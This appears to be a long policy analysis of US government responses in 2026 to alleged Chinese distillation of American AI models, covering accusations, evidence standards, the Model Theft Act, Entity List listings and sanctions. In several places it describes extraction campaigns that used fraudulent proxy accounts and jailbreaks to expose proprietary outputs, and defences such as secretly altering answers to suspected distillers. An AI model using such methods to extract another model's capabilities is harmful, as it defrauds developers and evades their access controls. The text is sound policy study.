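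How the government made its June decision is a separate problem. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* called export controls a blunt tool. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A private letter without published reasons encourages such suspicions and gives other developers no guidance. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

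The chip rule is a better model in this respect because it has a published threshold, a comment period and time for existing users to apply. Chips are also easier to license than model outputs because a supplier can count them and knows where it shipped them. A public rule requiring a licence to serve companies under Chinese control would work for large, openly declared customers, and developers could keep judging individual accounts. Commerce would need clearer authority from Congress to write such a rule. It could have stopped OpenAI's and Google's sales to the Singapore subsidiaries, but not the campaign of 25,000 fraudulent accounts, whose operators would not have applied for a licence.

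## Naming those responsible: the US memorandum, the joint advisory and diplomacy

A government can apply a licence rule to all Chinese companies alike, but to protest or impose penalties it has to decide which of them distilled an American model. In September 2026 three US agencies named six companies and listed the models involved, though parts of those lists conflict with the models' release dates.

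### What an accusation has to establish

An official who accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude needs separate evidence for each of four claims: that someone collected Claude's answers in bulk, that this person was working for Moonshot, that Moonshot's management ordered or approved the collection, and that Moonshot trained a model on the answers.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What else could explain that evidence |
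|---|---|---|
| Someone collected the answers | the developer's records of prompts and accounts | testing, or a customer with a popular app |
| They worked for this company | payment cards, internet addresses, staff members' public profiles | a proxy with many customers, or a borrowed identity |
| Management ordered it | internal messages, contracts, former employees | an engineer or contractor acting alone |
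| The company trained on the answers | training files, research papers, tests of the student | chatbot text from the web, or a dataset that others collected |

Suppose an investigator is 95 per cent sure of the first claim and 90, 80 and 70 per cent sure of the other three, assuming in each case that the earlier claims are true. The chance that all four are true is only 48 per cent.

A developer is best placed to prove the first claim, but its records don't cover what happens to the answers after they leave its servers. Intelligence agencies may be able to read a company's internal messages, which could prove the last two claims, but publishing the messages would reveal how the agencies got them.

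A developer can sometimes test the last claim. Suppose suspicious accounts send 1,000 maths problems that each have two equally good solutions, and the developer tosses a coin for each problem to decide which to send. A student model that never saw those answers should match the coin tosses about 500 times, and would very rarely match more than 550 by luck. A student that matches 600 almost certainly learned from the answers, though it may have got them from a dataset or another student. The test can miss a student that learned the subject without remembering individual solutions. Even proof of training would not show how much the student gained, which Just Security considers difficult to measure from outside.

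How sure an accuser should be depends on the consequences of the accusation. A developer can close an account on suspicion and reopen it after an appeal, but if a government wrongly names a company, that company may lose foreign customers who never hear of the correction.

### The White House memorandum of April 2026

American officials made such accusations long before they published any details. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation to build its models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he did not describe the evidence.

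Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. He addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Lawfare quotes him blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Anthropic had published very similar findings two months earlier, so readers could not tell how much the government had found itself.

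Kratsios also conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

He also promised to share warnings with developers and said the government would help them detect extraction. Neither step needed a new law. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government would also work with industry on how to hold distillers accountable, so the choice of penalties was left for later. IAPS wanted the White House to follow up with specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

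The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Fudan University saw the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress and especially its open-source models.

### The six companies

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

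| Company | When | Teachers listed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 entries, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | coding, customer service, image creation |
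| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | reasoning |

The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence for this. If "billions" meant 50 billion tokens, that would be about a thousandth of the 45 trillion that Inkling was first trained on. A small amount of well-chosen material can matter a lot late in training, but the agencies would have to show what the distilled material added.

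The agencies make another weak argument when they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the model's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. The distilled data may also have been cheap, since the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost $3,000 at an assumed two cents each. But the agencies may have meant what DeepSeek would have spent to produce such data without an American model, which could be far more.

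### Checking the lists against release dates

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models listed in its entry "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but some of them came out later. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed at the end of September. The first versions of V3 and R1, the DeepSeek models allegedly trained on the listed models' outputs, also came out in December 2024 and January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem.

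| Student named | First released | Latest teacher listed | Teacher released | Later version that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | none (last updated May 2025) |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | M2.1, December 2025 |

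The agencies most likely used "V3" and "M2" to mean whole families of models and gave the wrong end date for DeepSeek's campaign. They may also have merged two lists, one of models that DeepSeek used for training by mid-2025 and another of models it queried later. In theory, DeepSeek could have had access to a model before its release, but access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 several months early is very unlikely. None of this clears DeepSeek, but it means that readers cannot rely on the advisory to determine which teacher model contributed to which student model.

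Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight OpenAI model whose licence permits distillation. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account, a proxy or a false name. Perhaps the agencies listed every American model they found in Moonshot's work, whether or not Moonshot had permission to use it. Moonshot may also have used this small model for a routine task such as sorting training examples.

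The entry also suggests that the agencies had sources beyond OpenAI's account records, which would not reveal the use of a downloaded model. They may have learned of it from intelligence, a former employee, a company that hosted the model or Moonshot's own publications. If they have evidence from inside Moonshot, they may know more about its training than any other developer could.

Two other entries in Moonshot's list look copied from someone's records without much checking. The list has both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also has GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before the campaign described. That entry may refer to GPT-3.5 or to answers collected earlier.

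The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 depends on dates that the agencies do not give. Fable was available from 9 to 12 June 2026 and again from 1 July. In July, China's Commerce Ministry argued that the short interval between American and Chinese releases counted against distillation, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is a fair objection to the idea that a company built a whole model from a rival's answers in a few weeks, but a weaker one to the idea that Moonshot improved an almost finished model, since training on tens of millions of collected answers can take as little as a day.

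In their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies provide no sample prompts, account records or token counts for each company, and do not state how confident they are in each attribution. Publishing the number of tokens taken from each teacher model each month would have resolved the confusion over dates without exposing an informant.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write that the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not accuse the government of ordering the campaigns. If they used "likely" as US intelligence reports conventionally do, to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, they allow a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present this awareness as an inference, without direct evidence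 of state direction.

A government that knows about a campaign might have ordered it, paid for it, tolerated it or only read about it in a newspaper. After February 2026, any Chinese official who followed the news knew what Anthropic had alleged. Under the usual rules of international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled the company. Knowledge alone is not enough. The phrase is therefore a better basis for asking Beijing to stop the companies than for treating their campaigns as acts of the Chinese state.

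### Altering the answers

The agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes several ways to alter the answers. A developer can make them less useful as training examples by shortening the reasoning, reaching a correct answer by a different route or varying the style. It can also send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it can secretly alter the responses more generally.

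Secrecy matters because a distiller that noticed the change would switch accounts, and the agencies report that Chinese companies already check for such defences.

However, developers would also give worse answers to honest customers. Suppose 100 of a developer's 10,000 heaviest accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The developer then downgrades 90 distillers' accounts and 198 honest ones. A customer whose account is closed can appeal, but one who secretly gets a weaker model may only conclude that the product has become worse. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users now have reason to wonder whether this is happening to them. Those affected would be paying for one model and receiving another, as customers of dishonest grey-market resellers do.

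The agencies want developers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This protects researchers the developer knows, but a doctoral student who buys access like any other customer could still publish the weaker model's benchmark results under the stronger one's name.

Altered answers can also reach people who have no part in distillation. If Moonshot forwards Kimi users' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, those users receive whatever Anthropic sends. A shorter explanation would do them little harm, but an error planted in code could hurt them. Developers should therefore keep altered answers correct.

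Help Net Security also lists differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to outputs so that they reveal less. It applies to every customer, so providers don't need to identify distillers, but stronger protection makes answers less accurate for everyone.

### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded the day after the advisory. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral and common technique. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson did not address the allegations against individual companies.

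The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, since American companies disclose in their research reports that they have distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab's use of Kimi K2.5 is an example, but Moonshot's licence allowed it. The comparison therefore does not address the complaint about false names and evaded bans.

The ministry also objects to those bans. In Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the spokesperson said some American companies were abusing dominant market positions with "overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms" in their user agreements. On this view, a Chinese developer uses a false name because it cannot buy access under its own, and American security agencies are enforcing a private company's sales policy. The argument has some force against terms that exclude every customer in China. But a developer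 that is barred from buying Claude can still build its own model, and Anthropic has no obligation to sell to a competitor.

The spokesperson then threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States suppressed Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. In July, when American officials were threatening sanctions, the ministry had promised "all necessary measures". It made both threats in response to possible penalties and did not specify a measure in either. In September, it also offered professional discussions.

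Chinese regulators had been more accommodating in Chengdu in July, when they told American officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. The two governments disagree about when distillation is theft. An agreement against fake identities and stolen payment cards might be easier to reach, because China could accept it without conceding that distillation is wrong.

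### Allies and summits

On 24 April, the day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their host governments about adversarial distillation. Those countries can help even if they have no AI developers. Most of the accounts in the Moonshot campaign that Anthropic described in September appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so authorities there could ask who had opened them, or investigate local companies that run proxies.

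In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI call for a coordinated response that includes allied nations, but no foreign agency co-authored the advisory. A month later the same three agencies published *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) with NCSC-UK and agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain. The later publication includes a list of technical indicators that network operators can download and check against their own systems.

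The absence of allied signatures on the distillation advisory does not show that allies refused to sign it, or that anyone asked them to. Hacking is a crime in all six countries and has victims around the world, while most complaints about distillation have come from American companies. A foreign agency would have to rely on American evidence to endorse the findings. Businesses in allied countries also use Chinese open-weight models, which gives their governments a reason for caution.

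Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 after NSTM-4. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials could raise distillation in that dialogue. Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", so he seems unlikely to trade wider access to American models for a promise to stop distilling them.

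Their November summit in Shenzhen did not settle the dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. In an interview quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips.

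The new chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions, but Beijing's account of the talks did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China could retaliate strongly by restricting its exports of rare earths and other minerals. An economist quoted by The Straits Times thought Beijing should hold off on new rare earth controls because they would destroy the trade truce.

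An agreement on distillation would have a precedent. In September 2015, a year after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" the theft of commercial secrets through hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise. A similar promise on distillation would make evidence of government awareness much more important, because the United States would have to show that Beijing knew about a campaign and supported it.

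## Penalising foreign companies: the Model Theft Act, the Entity List and sanctions

The US government can restrict what foreign companies buy, where they bank and who invests in them. The September advisory imposed none of these restrictions on the six companies it named. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened penalties in July 2026, but by early December the government had announced none for distillation. The Model Theft Act would give officials a procedure and deadlines for considering penalties but leave the final decision to them.

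### What counts as a model extraction attack

Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, two Republican members of the House from Michigan, introduced the bill on 15 April 2026. Their text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a model extraction attack by its purpose and its means. The purpose must be to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The means must include at least one of the following:

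- getting around an access control, such as an identity check or a ban on users in certain countries
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model

The teacher must be a closed model with an American owner. Training that the owner permits is never an attack.

Officials could infer a distiller's purpose from the circumstances, since distillers rarely state it. The bill mentions the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule.

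The penalties apply to "entities of concern". This term covers any foreign person or company that is located or headquartered in China or Russia, has its ultimate parent there, or acts under the direction of someone who meets either condition. Officials could add other countries under a US arms embargo. ChainCo, the hypothetical Singapore company with a Chinese parent, would qualify. TrioCo, with three unrelated Chinese shareholders, would qualify only if one of them directed it.

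Another, much broader category covers any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack, wherever they are. A French developer could therefore become an entity of concern by distilling Claude. The term applies only to foreigners, so it excludes American developers.

The bill separately covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreign entities that knowingly supply accounts to entities of concern whose location would otherwise bar them under the developer's rules. A provider can qualify without helping anyone train a model. Any foreign person in China is an entity of concern, so a proxy service that sells Claude to students in Beijing would qualify. Disguising users' locations so that people in China can speak freely online would not by itself bring a service under this definition.

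### Three test cases

Suppose a ring in Shenzhen opens 8,000 accounts under false names and sells ten million of Claude's answers to a Chinese developer that ordered them for training. The sponsors had this case in mind, and the bill's definition easily covers it because the developer directed an attack and the ring carried it out. People who open an account for a dollar without learning who will use it, as some Indonesians did, are probably not covered, because a provider must act knowingly.

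Suppose a Dutch university buys access to an OpenAI model under its own name, collects 200,000 answers, trains a chatbot on them and publishes both. OpenAI's terms forbid training competing models, so if the chatbot competes with OpenAI's, the university has committed a model extraction attack and become an entity of concern. If it published the answers only so that others could study them, it lacked the required purpose, although officials might infer that purpose from so many systematic requests.

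A Chinese developer that downloads the university's dataset and trains on it has probably not committed an attack, because the definition concerns querying, which the developer has not done. The university would then face more legal risk than the developer.

In the third case, a Canadian start-up uses 3,000 answers to train a program that sorts customers' emails, then sells the program. If the answers came from SpaceXSI under enterprise terms that forbid training any AI system, this is an attack. If they came from Google, which bans only training models that compete with its services, it probably isn't. Smaller breaches, such as two employees sharing a login, don't matter unless the start-up is also training a model.

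Maldonado supports the bill but makes four criticisms of it in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The first, which the start-up's position illustrates, is that the bill relies heavily on terms of service, private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would instead define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities.

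| Case | Bill as introduced | Maldonado's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with 8,000 false accounts | covered | covered |
| Dutch university's chatbot | covered if the terms forbid the training | not covered |
| Canadian start-up's email sorter | depends on whose model it used | not covered |
| Chinese-owned subsidiary that buys answers openly and trains a rival model on them | covered if the terms forbid the training | not covered |

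Maldonado's definition deals sensibly with the university and the start-up, but it would not cover the subsidiary in the last row. OpenAI and Google have openly sold access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, and one of these could train a competing model on the answers without committing account fraud. Congress could instead count a breach of terms only when a company under Chinese or Russian control collects answers on a large scale. That would spare the university and the start-up but still cover the subsidiary.

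### The assessment and its deadlines

The government would first have to assess which entities of concern have carried out extraction attacks and which provide networks of fraudulent accounts. It would also identify any foreign government agencies that helped them, estimate the number of attempted attacks over two calendar years, and plan how to enlist allies.

Huizenga's original text put the State Department in charge of the assessment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill on 22 April to give the Commerce Department that role, and then approved it 43 to 0, according to IAPS.

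| Step | Deadline after enactment | If enacted on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 180 days | 30 June 2027 |
| Report to Congress and public guidance on defences | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
| Vote on Entity List placement | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
| Updated reports | every year for three years | to 2030 |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s official estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), put the cost of the amended bill at $35 million through 2031 and the extra work at five full-time jobs. CBO expected the new export controls and sanctions to affect very few additional people and companies. It also described the bill as requiring Commerce to share information about threats with American developers, so Commerce and the developers would warn each other.

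Commerce would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website. Officials would have to list any company that the assessment identified as having conducted or directed an attack in the past year, whether or not they also penalised it. Account network providers that only sold access would not appear on the list, but they could still face penalties.

The one-year limit would exclude DeepSeek's distillation from an assessment completed in June 2027, because the agencies date it to between late 2024 and mid-2025. The requests that Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded to Claude in July 2026 might still count, if officials concluded that DeepSeek had used them for training.

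The introduced text has a similar problem with the Entity List. It requires a vote only on companies identified through the routine monitoring that follows the first assessment. Read literally, it would exclude companies found only in the first assessment, and the vote due on day 210 could cover only attacks in the preceding 30 days. This might be a deliberate second chance for companies that stop, but a drafting error seems more likely. IAPS recommends matching the wording to the sanctions clause, which covers companies identified at either stage.

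### Other criticisms of the bill

Maldonado's second criticism is that she expects the public list to be based largely on what AI companies disclose, which could harm a wrongly identified organisation. She wants officials to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing. The bill already requires an unclassified report to Congress, but officials could put everything about a particular company in the report's classified annex. A public summary would also give a listed company specific evidence to contest. The bill as introduced has no procedure for contesting it, and officials could keep the list online for up to five years.

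Third, she asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group that favours a tougher China policy, replies that the bill already separates authorised distillation from theft. That protects researchers whom the developer has authorised. Security researchers who only test a model are also safe, because testing does not involve training another one. But a researcher who uses a model's harmful answers to train a filter that blocks them has developed "another AI model", and could need the developer's permission to publish work that embarrasses the developer.

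Finally, Maldonado argues that the US government should explain how its own practices fit the standard it sets for others. She cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of some kinds of military requests. Such refusals give the Pentagon a reason to use training to get around them. The bill covers only foreigners, so it could not apply to the Pentagon, and Maldonado accepts that distilling a lawfully bought model is different from fraud. An explanation would mainly help American diplomats answer the charge of double standards.

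IAPS thinks the bill does too little. It wants agencies to be allowed to share reports, and it wants the assessment to examine whether antitrust and privacy law keep developers from warning each other. IAPS would also bar federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, and would require annual reports for at least five years instead of three. One extraction campaign that Anthropic reported lasted 45 days, so a company could finish one and release the student model long before the next report. Commerce's routine monitoring is meant to fill that gap, but the bill does not specify how often Commerce must check.

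### What Entity List placement would cost

The Commerce Department usually refuses licences to supply companies on the Entity List. But a listing doesn't freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying its products, using its models or investing in it.

How much a Chinese developer would lose depends on what it can still buy under the existing chip restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. Listing Alibaba itself would have put those 75,000 chips at risk. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the chip model concerned, so by December the threat was somewhat weaker. It is weaker still against a company that obtains chips illegally. IAPS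 cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

A company on the Entity List could still query an American model without breaking the export rules, because Commerce treats an answer from a cloud service differently from a shipment of technology. Just Security expects American cloud providers and API intermediaries to spend more on screening customers after a listing, and cautious ones might refuse the company, which would close accounts held under its real name.

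Z.AI's experience suggests that putting a company on the Entity List might do little to deter distillation. Commerce listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise. A year later it raised more than half a billion dollars by selling shares in Hong Kong. The US agencies now accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. If they are right, it was still querying American models after more than a year on the list. The comparison is imperfect, since a company listed for military work has no reason to expect that stopping distillation would get it removed.

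### What blocking sanctions would cost

Blocking sanctions go much further. Under the bill, the President could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to freeze all of a company's property that is in the United States or held by Americans, and to forbid all transactions in it. American banks would have to refuse the company's payments, cloud providers would have to stop renting to it, and investors could not buy its shares. The Treasury normally also blocks any company that is at least 50 per cent owned by blocked parties. ChainCo would therefore be blocked along with its Chinese parent, which owns it through a holding company.

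The bill makes exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid, for American intelligence and law enforcement work, and for travel to the United Nations. The travel exception appears to be standard wording, because the bill contains no travel ban.

A blocked company could not lawfully buy answers from a developer's model, even under its own name. If it used a false name, it would commit an offence by causing the developer to violate the sanctions. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also impose civil penalties on Americans who did not know they were dealing with a blocked company, so developers would have a strong reason to check customers more carefully. Sanctions do not physically prevent queries, so a distiller that already hides behind Indonesian identities would continue to do so, though its proxies and their payment companies would run a greater risk.

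Blocking a large company would hurt Americans too. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and American shareholders could be unable to sell them without a licence. Just Security expects trouble for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends general licences and time to wind down existing contracts. It is unclear whether sanctions could stop Americans from downloading such models, because IEEPA exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

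The President could already use IEEPA, but he would need to declare a national emergency or rely on an existing one, such as the one President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. The bill as introduced doesn't waive this requirement, so its main contribution would be the assessment and the public record behind any sanctions.

### The intellectual property law of 2022

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 leaves the President less choice. He must report every year on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. He must then impose at least five of twelve penalties on each company in the report, unless he decides that waiving them is in the national interest. The twelve include blocking its property, putting it on the Entity List, and banning American loans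 or investment. He can also bar a company's executives from the country.

| What the company might lose | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips and software | needs a licence, usually refused | yes | if the President chooses export limits or blocking |
| Rented American computing power | not directly | yes | if he chooses blocking |
| American banking | no | yes | if he chooses a banking penalty or blocking |
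| American investors | no | yes | if he chooses an investment ban or blocking |
| API access under its own name | not directly | yes | if he chooses blocking |
| API access under a false name | no | illegal, but still possible | illegal if he chooses blocking, but still possible |

This law could be used against distillers only if the model's answers are trade secrets, which is hard to show when the developer sells them to anyone. IAPS therefore proposes that Congress deem every entity identified under the Model Theft Act to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft.

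That would make the 2022 penalties much easier to use, but it would also cover people who stole no secrets. A proxy that sold students in Beijing access to Claude for homework would be legally tied to trade secret theft because it knowingly evaded a location rule. Congress could avoid this by limiting the provision to entities that extracted hidden reasoning traces, which developers keep secret.

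### The listings that Commerce held back

An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but Commerce never published the listing, according to two people cited in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a June Reuters report in The Straits Times. More than 100 other companies were in the same position, including the memory chipmaker CXMT. The committee approved DeepSeek before Anthropic published its accusation, and Reuters describes different concerns from 2025. A State Department official said that year that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

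By then, Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. Commerce did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the gap. An obvious explanation for its caution is China's control over rare earth minerals that American carmakers, chip companies and defence firms need.

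The delay also had downsides outside AI. Some of the unlisted companies had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland. American suppliers might have recognised DeepSeek without a list, but they were unlikely to recognise these companies.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July renewed the pressure. On 21 July Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built models on theft, and said the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" in Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable. On 23 July Bessent threatened Entity List designations as well as sanctions. The Treasury can impose sanctions, but Commerce publishes the Entity List, so Bessent could not add companies to it himself. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop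 China from Freeriding on American AI*, supported punishing industrial-scale fraud but not distillation as such, and argued that existing law was sufficient.

By October, the United States had not listed any company over distillation. American and Chinese negotiators held an eighth round of trade talks from 20 to 23 September, ahead of the Washington summit. On 9 November, China extended its suspension of measures against 11 American companies by two months, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). On the same day, Commerce extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January. Listing DeepSeek or Moonshot in those weeks could have endangered both extensions.

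### Whether discretion is a strength

Just Security argues that the bill is right to let the President impose sanctions without requiring him to. If sanctions were automatic, he could not postpone them, trade them for something else or lift the threat in return for verifiable promises. A Chinese developer that knew it would be punished whatever it did would have no reason to stop.

The argument is sound if the developer believes the threat. Suppose distillation saves a company $50 million and being listed would cost it $400 million. Distilling is worthwhile if the company puts its chance of being listed below one in eight. After DeepSeek spent a year approved for listing but not listed, a sensible executive might estimate the chance at one in twenty, which makes the expected cost only $20 million.

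The bill would do little to change that estimate. It would require the committee to vote, but the committee had already voted on DeepSeek, and the listing then stalled at the Commerce Department, which was supposed to publish it. The amended bill also puts Commerce in charge of the assessment. Congress could require Commerce to publish an approved listing within a set period, such as 60 days, or explain the delay to Congress in writing. The President would keep his discretion over sanctions but could no longer hold back a listing without Congress knowing.

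### The listings of November 2026

Commerce added seven companies to the list on 23 November, the first additions since October 2025 according to *Nvidia scandal widens*, from the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg. They were Megaspeed International (the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China), five related companies, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions.

Commerce justified the listings by citing a significant risk that the seven were or could become involved in diverting advanced computing products, but gave no details of any violation by Apex, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, in a statement quoted by The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

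CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed will now probably be unable to get more American chips, but the listing alone does not forbid OpenAI or Google from letting Apex query their models.

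These listings show that Commerce was willing to act against a Chinese company's subsidiary during the truce, but not that it would do so over distillation. Commerce acted after reports that a former Megaspeed executive was a suspected Chinese spy with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, and ten days after Bessent publicly complained that it had not listed Megaspeed. All seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so Commerce still avoided listing anyone in mainland China.

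### The Select Committee's proposals and prosecution

The House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, published its own proposals in April in a report titled *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. The committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026) says the report documents industrial-scale fraud against American developers. According to The Straits Times, the report identified two public software tools and three intermediaries that give Chinese companies and universities access to closed American models.

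The committee wants the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial espionage and to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. It also recommends referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, which the Model Theft Act does not provide for. The Act's criminal penalties apply to sanctions violations, and distillation itself would not become a crime.

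Prosecutors could charge economic espionage, but they would have to prove that the distiller took a trade secret. Wire fraud may be easier to prove because it concerns the lies a distiller tells to gain access. A distiller could object that it paid the full price and so cheated nobody. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), holding that someone who wins a contract by lying can be guilty of fraud without intending to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the model's answers, or access to them, count as property.

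A trial would also test the evidence in public, and prosecutors would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. But China does not extradite its citizens, so a Chinese developer's executives would be unlikely to appear unless they travelled abroad. Proxy operators and brokers in countries that have extradition treaties with the United States would be easier to bring to trial. Charging a few of them might disrupt distillation more than indicting an executive who never leaves China.

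### The bill's chances in Congress

No full House vote on the Model Theft Act had been reported by early December, and the tracker LegiPlex listed no companion bill in June. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in Brown University's student magazine, was still urging Congress to pass the Act.

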